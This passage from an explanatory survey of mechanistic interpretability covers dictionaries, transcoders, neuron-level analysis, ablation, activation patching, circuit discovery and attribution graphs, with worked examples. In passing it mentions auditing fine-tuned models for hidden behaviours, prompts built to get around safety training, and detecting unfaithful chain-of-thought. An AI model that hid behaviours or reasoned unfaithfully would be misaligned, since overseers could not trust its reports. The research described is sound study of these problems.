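A convincing label also isn't evidence that the network learned anything. In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar failures in machine learning, including SAEs that yield plausible features from networks with random weights. One likely reason is that a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond to Hebrew text just because Hebrew uses different tokens.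 Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they compared heat maps from trained and random classifiers.

Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries on practical tasks, though, like probes, these supervised methods only work when someone knows what to look for.

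Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption behind the dictionaries, that a direction stands for one feature and its length for the feature's strength. He found a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing negative text, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model produces itself. He replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural direction, and he accepts that some features may still be linear.

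### Replacing computations and splitting weights

An SAE describes the activations at one place but not the step that produced them. A transcoder imitates the step. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a wide layer of which only a few units are active at a time:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec max(0, W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Each transcoder unit has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so researchers can follow a feature from one layer to the next by comparing what one transcoder writes with what the next one reads. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) extends the method to attention in GPT-2. Two transcoders learn features for a head's queries and keys, with about 10 to 20 active per token, and the training rewards them for reproducing the head's attention pattern.

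Because a transcoder learns from inputs and outputs, it can match both but misrepresent the computation between them. Similarly, x² − y² gives the same result as (x − y)(x + y) but uses different steps. A transcoder also has the other weaknesses of a learned dictionary, including approximation errors.

Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

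W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There are many ways to do this, and training looks for one in which only a few components matter for any given input. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) splits into

2 × (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

If the network only receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), each input requires only one of the two components, because the other returns 0. Splitting the same matrix into its two rows would be just as exact, but every input would require both rows.

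A mechanism may consist of several components, so researchers have to group them, and the result depends on how they measure similarity between components. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and changed only this measure. He had predicted that grouping components by how they affect the output would work best, but grouping components that matter on the same inputs recovered known mechanisms better. It is harder to tell which grouping is right when the mechanisms are not known in advance.

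### The case for reading neurons directly

In 2026, several groups argued that learned dictionaries were often unnecessary. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on the verb task. They ranked the parts by attribution score, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those neurons to their average activation removed almost all of it.

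That made the neuron circuits about as small as the SAE circuits, but the result depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values and passes attribution back through the rest. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the model rather than an approximation of it. The main test covers only four simple sentence patterns and does not address whether a circuit found this way is the only valid one.

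Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to popularise the idea of superposition, now thinks that its best-known examples were misread. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, and says that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that the small ones use a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for particular cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that it happens in the network itself.

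For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, so the audit counts each sign, or pole, separately:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

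The percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this with the example of a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron covers more topics if the threshold for counting weak activations is low. Recursive generalization is also hard to test by looking at neurons in a trained network, since people can think of a link between almost any two topics. A more convincing test would mix sets of examples from real neurons with randomly combined sets and ask raters to tell them apart.

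*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports three further tests. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations to 0 for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that people can mostly ignore weak activations. However, Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, and a small average rise could hide large effects on rare texts.

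Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier parts of the network caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Because this analysis defines a neuron's meaning by what it does in the network, two topics that look unrelated in the text can belong to one mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

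AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them, and Tigges and colleagues tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description like "text about Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded equally to Utah. Simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token is harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

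Support also came from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron does one thing when judged by its output, even though it is polysemantic in what activates it. An automated description based on its inputs doesn't mention "John".

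Some of this consistency follows from the architecture, since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. The vector could still combine unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, so they may have missed contributions that the model can't express in words.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are in practice. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained vectors for steering models. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models without having to train a dictionary for each one.

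### How many neurons a prediction needs

The 2.9% result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) runs the test in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it finds the smallest share of neurons that must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

The share falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it goes from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the idea that bigger models have more specialised neurons. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, show the same pattern:

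| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also excludes the neurons in the Qwen model's shared expert. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

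The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that receives only tokens about chemistry will have neurons that respond only to chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

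This is all compatible with the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A prediction could depend on 286,000 neurons even if each one had a short, accurate description.

The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for nonsense, for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and for prompts designed to get around its safety training. Developers most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly, and a neuron with a clear role in ordinary text may have a different role in those cases.

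### Where superposition may remain

The evidence for readable neurons is compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. K2-Horizon's 32B model has 1.7 million neurons that write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, so at most 5,120 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to each other. If the neurons represent many more things than that, the stream has to hold them in superposition, even if every neuron is readable.

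Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects exactly this division, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost the network more than it gained.
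- One method of parameter decomposition found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons held many extra features, there should be more.

In the triangle, when one feature is active, the nonlinear function clips the two false readings of −0.5 to zero. A neuron that reads one feature can therefore remove interference from the stream. If each neuron read a mixture of features instead, the interference would pass through to the next layer.

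A language model may store more facts than it has neurons. This wouldn't necessarily require superposition in the neurons, because the model could store facts as combinations of neurons. For example, 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs, even if each neuron stands for only one thing, such as France or capital cities. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

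### Would readable neurons make a readable network?

Critics quoted by MIT Technology Review doubted that Cammarata's findings change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what the parts represent is different from knowing how they work together.

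The number of parts is one obstacle. Gemma's largest model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and a person reading their labels at five seconds each would take more than 16 days without a break. Neuron labels also leave out the attention heads, which determine where information goes.

There are far more connections than neurons. We can calculate the direct effect of one neuron on a later one, called a virtual weight, by taking the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. The 32B model has about 1.4 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and hardly any of their virtual weights will be exactly 0, because even random directions overlap slightly.

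Many of the connections may be irrelevant. In the triangle, the virtual weight between any two different features is −0.5, although nothing in the task links them. An earlier article on the Transformer Circuits Thread studied such links in a toy model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines an interference weight as a link that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and points out that even a perfect set of features would have them. Two features may have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text, so someone reading only the weights would find connections that the model never uses. Anthropic researchers saw many such pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku over millions of tokens.

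To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues scored each weight in a one-layer transformer by how much it changes the output and whether that change improves predictions. Both scores depend on the texts the model receives, so the weights alone are not enough to tell them apart.

Particular behaviours may be much easier to interpret than the whole network. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' verb circuit only have to preserve a preference between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average, whereas the 286,000 neurons in Gemma have to keep the model's predictions almost intact on any text. In another circuit, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and changing those groups changed the answer. A person can read through groups this small and test each step by intervening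 on it.

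## Causal role: interventions and circuits

An intervention changes one part of a model, lets the rest run as usual and measures what happens to the output. The causal role of a part is what the output would be if that part took another value. For a regression, nobody needs to run the experiment, because the answer follows from the equation. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe a fictional clinic that scores patients with chest pain:

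score = 1.0 × abnormal ECG + 1.0 × raised troponin + 0.5 × over 65 − 1.0 × clear non-cardiac cause

Each input is 0 or 1, and patients who score at least 2 see a cardiologist the same day. An older patient with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then finds raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient sees a cardiologist that day. Anyone can work this out in advance. When a doctor asks the clinic's chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

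In a transformer, the effect of one part also depends on the values of many others, so researchers have to measure it.

### Removing a part

Ablation removes a part by replacing its activation with another value. We can try the three common replacement values on the blood pressure formula. It predicts 140 for the 60-year-old who eats 10 grams of salt a day, and the salt term contributes 10 of that.

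- *Zero ablation* sets the term to 0. The prediction falls to 130, which describes someone who eats no salt at all.
- *Mean ablation* uses the average over a dataset. If the average patient eats 8 grams, the prediction is 138.
- *Resampling ablation* uses the value from another randomly chosen input. A patient who eats 5 grams gives 135 and one who eats 12 gives 142. Researchers usually repeat this and average the results.

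Mean ablation and averaged resampling give the same answer in a linear formula, but they can differ in a network. Suppose a part takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the next step squares it, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets the part to 0 and the output drops to 0, which wrongly suggests that the part's sign matters. Resampling leaves the output at 1. The part is never 0 when the network runs normally, and unnatural states like this are one reason interventions can mislead.

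### Copying a part from another run

Ablation shows that a part matters but not which information it carries. Activation patching tests for that information using two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". The altered prompt has "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", so the answer is "Sacramento". We measure the output as the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento".

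Suppose this measure is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the altered one. We now run the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run, and the measure rises to 2.5. The patch has recovered

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

of the difference. We can also patch in the other direction, by copying the altered activation into the clean run. If the measure then falls from 4 to 3.4, the patch has removed only 0.6 / 6 = 10% of the difference.

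These results don't contradict each other. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests sufficiency, or whether this part alone can bring the behaviour back. Copying an altered activation into the clean run tests necessity, or whether the behaviour needs this part. The OR and AND models separate the two. Let both inputs be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run, and patch only x₁:

| Patch | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
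|---|---|---|
| Clean x₁ into the altered run | recovers 100% | recovers 0% |
| Altered x₁ into the clean run | removes 0% | removes 100% |

x₁ is sufficient but not necessary with OR, and necessary but not sufficient with AND. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss the part completely in one of the two models. In the invented Dallas example, 75% recovery and a 10% loss suggest that other parts carry the same information.

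Barez and colleagues warn that the recovery formula breaks down when the two prompts have similar scores. If the prompts score 4 and 3.9, a patch that moves the score by 0.2 has a recovery of 200%. Recovery is negative when a patch pushes the output the wrong way.

### Finding a circuit

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the part of a model's computational graph causally responsible for a specific behaviour. The graph's nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, and an edge runs from one node to another that reads its output. Path patching replaces an activation along only one edge. It can show, for example, that a head matters because of what it sends to one later head, even though many other parts also read its output.

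An algorithm called ACDC automates the search for circuits. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the output measure by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes that edge. Each test requires a separate run of the model. K2-Horizon's 32B model has 4,096 attention heads and 64 MLP layers, so there are about 8.5 million pairs in which one component can receive the other's output.

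Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once with gradients:

effect of an edge ≈ gradient of the measure × (clean activation − altered activation)

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching an activation. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The estimate is exact if the measure is linear in the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the measure equals the activation h up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger, and h is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run. Patching changes the measure by 1, but the estimate is 0 if the gradient is taken in the clean run, where it is 0, and 3 if it is taken in the altered run, where it is 1.

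A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two inputs, like integrated gradients. Here the average is 1/3, and 1/3 × 3 gives the correct effect of 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which have 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. Where the results differed noticeably, EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits. Checking the circuits afterwards was the slowest step, so the comparison used only 100 examples per task.

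### Scoring a circuit

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. They then do the reverse. Arora and colleagues use these two scores, where m is the output measure:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

completeness = (m(everything but the circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

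A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good. This measure is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the rest of the model 0.7, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.06.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. In the OR model, a circuit that contains only x₁ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because x₂ still produces the same output when the circuit is removed.

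The whole model would pass both tests, so a circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. In practice, researchers trade size against faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, picks the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. A threshold of 95% would generally give a larger circuit for the same behaviour.

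A circuit can also score well because the test is lenient. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected parts, including ones the search did not pick. This can make a circuit look better than it is. Averages can also hide failures, since recoveries of 150% on one prompt and 50% on another average to 100%. Many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They recommend comparing every circuit with random sets of parts of the same size.

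### A network that adds on a clock

The most complete account of a transformer's algorithm is of a very small model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

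The network turned out to treat addition as rotation. It represents a number a as a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the circle goes round. It then combines the points for a and b with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives sin(w(a + b)). Finally, the score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of terms of the form

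cos(w(a + b − c))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One circle would be enough in principle, but the runner-up would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 gets 0.998. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer off by 8 gets only 1.4, because its cosines for k = 35 and k = 52 are negative.

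Several kinds of evidence support this account. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the circles also appear in its weights. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, the error rose sharply, but removing everything else did no harm, so the five frequencies are necessary and, at this last step, sufficient.

The task made the network much easier to interpret than a language model, because the researchers could run it on every possible input and already knew the mathematics of remainders. Someone looking for the method people use, adding the numbers and then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, would not have found it.

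### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Across many such sentences, the correct name scored on average 3.56 higher than the other, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

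The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching and found a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads. Its main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. A second group moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

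"Interpretability in the Wild" tested a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small by mean-ablating all the other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with three different names. With only the circuit's heads intact, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.10 on average, 87% of the full model's margin. The MLP layers kept running, so the circuit explains which heads move the information but not everything the model does with it.

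Completeness was harder to achieve. When the researchers ablated the main name movers, other heads took over the copying, and the margin fell by only about 5%. They added these backup heads to the circuit. In a stricter test than the completeness score above, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made them behave differently, so the circuit was still missing some of the mechanism.

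Automatic methods do not always do as well as this manual search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used plain EAP to select 5% of GPT-2's edges for several versions of this task. Even on the kind of sentence used to find them, the circuits had faithfulness scores from −0.85 to 0.40, where 1 is a full match. The result covers one circuit size and the cruder gradient method, but it shows that the highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit.

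### Attribution graphs

Knowing that a head is in a circuit doesn't reveal what the head represents. Attribution graphs use features rather than heads as nodes, and describe how a model produced one token in response to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

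The method first builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP layers. Its features can write to all later layers, unlike those of an ordinary transcoder. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

The replacement is far from perfect. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

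To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its activations.
2. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. If one entry should be 10 and the features add up to 8, the error term is 2.
3. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run.

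The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. It is built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the incoming edges add up to the input of t. Each feature thus has its own small linear formula, and an edge is a contribution like 0.5 × age in the blood pressure model. The error terms are nodes too. They contribute to later features, but they have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them.

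Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the Dallas prompt to test whether Haiku works out the state first or has memorised the answer. The graph contains a two-step path, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". It also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

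The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

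The swap is strong evidence that an intermediate representation of the state affects the answer. It doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut. The interventions were also stronger than anything that happens in an ordinary run.

Arora and colleagues found much the same city-to-capital circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, although theirs consists of neurons instead of transcoder features. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

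In other tests, the graph's predictions were only partly right. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the path that computes the last digit of 36 + 59. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as one might expect if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they inhibited the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 one would expect from adding 6 to 6.

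Across many features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer, so long paths through a graph are less reliable than short ones.

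### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this share is hard to quantify, that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms cause some of the failures. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual text like this.

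Attribution graphs also don't explain how the model forms its attention patterns, because they treat those patterns as fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to fill this gap. Queries and keys are both computed from the residual stream, so writing the stream at each position as a sum of features turns the attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. At the second "Aunt", the important heads responded both to features for names in general and to features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these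 heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead.

The extension explains the score for one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores for all the others. With 200 features at each position, there are also 40,000 feature pairs to consider.

### How far circuits reach in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic, which developed circuit tracing, can now use the method too. Anthropic (2025) released open-source tools that produce attribution graphs for popular open models, and researchers have begun to automate how they read the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph and has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise what each group responds to and promotes. Its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

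Circuit size is still a problem. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, note that circuits built from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. Finding a circuit for an arbitrary question is also harder than finding one for a set of matched sentences. *Query Circuits* (2025) searched for circuits behind single answers to multiple-choice questions. Removing a circuit left the rest of the model with a very low score, as expected. But when the circuit alone also scored low, neither part could reproduce the answer, so the search had probably missed some of the edges the circuit needed.

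Each attribution graph explains only one token, so a 500-token answer would require 500 graphs. A graph for the last token may show that the model relied on an earlier sentence, but explaining that sentence takes more graphs.

Researchers can still trace particular links across several tokens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the features needed to detect them.

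*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in written reasoning and combines the results into a small graph for each sentence. This keeps the work manageable, but the graphs can miss what happens at the other tokens.

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), intervenes on the reasoning text rather than the network's internal parts. It divides the text into units such as sentences. By default it removes one earlier unit at a time, measures how the probability of later units changes, and fits linear equations to the results. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores predicted the models' behaviour better than the alternatives did. It can show that the ninth step depends on the second, but not how the network produces that dependence. As in the OR model, removing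 one unit at a time can also miss the influence of a fact that the reasoning states twice.

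## When an intervention is not a controlled experiment

Patching and ablation resemble laboratory experiments, in which researchers change something and record the outcome. A controlled experiment must change only one factor, hold everything else fixed, compare the outcome with a suitable control, and produce a result that extends to untested cases.

Each of the four conditions can fail in a transformer, even though transformers seem ideal for controlled experiments. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change a single activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment.

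### Changing only one thing

In the blood pressure formula, salt is a separate input, so we can change it from 10 grams to 5 without changing the others. An activation vector isn't divided into separate inputs like this. The vector at "Dallas" may encode the state, the size of the city and its football team, and copying in the vector from "Oakland" replaces all of them. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", something in the vector mattered, but the patch alone doesn't show that it was the state.

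The two prompts can also differ in more than one way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a favourable and an unfavourable film review that differ in an adjective and a verb. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, patching either word alone at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Sentiment, which an experimenter might treat as one factor, depends here on two words.

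Carefully chosen pairs of inputs reduce the problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small tracks the order of two names by comparing "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the same text beginning "Then, John and Mary". Such pairs are hard to find for many properties. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, an analysis can't recover them separately.

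### Later layers that compensate

Changing one term of a formula leaves the other terms the same, but when researchers change one layer's output in a network, every later layer recomputes its own output from the altered residual stream. Researchers therefore have to decide what to hold fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures. The direct effect of a layer is how much changing it would change the network's output if all other parts kept their normal values. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

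McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was mostly smaller than its direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because later layers rely on the ablated one. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less after the ablation. For middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2.0 to a token's score would lower the score by only 0.6.

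The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are an example of the same behaviour. The researchers who found them suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts of the model off, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and saw compensation in several families and sizes of model. The amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the lost head.

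Some of this compensation comes from the rescaling step before the output and needs no backup component. Suppose one head writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4), and the score is the sum of the two entries after we divide the vector by its length. With both heads, the length is 5 and the score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Without the first head, the length is 4 and the score is 1.0. The second head still writes the same vector, but its contribution rises from 0.8 to 1.0, which offsets a third of the 0.6 lost by removing the first head.

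A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that researchers can see the importance of redundant parts, like the two inputs of the OR model, only by removing them together. The direct effect better measures what a part contributes in the intact network, while the total effect measures how much the network loses without it.

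### Activations the network never produces

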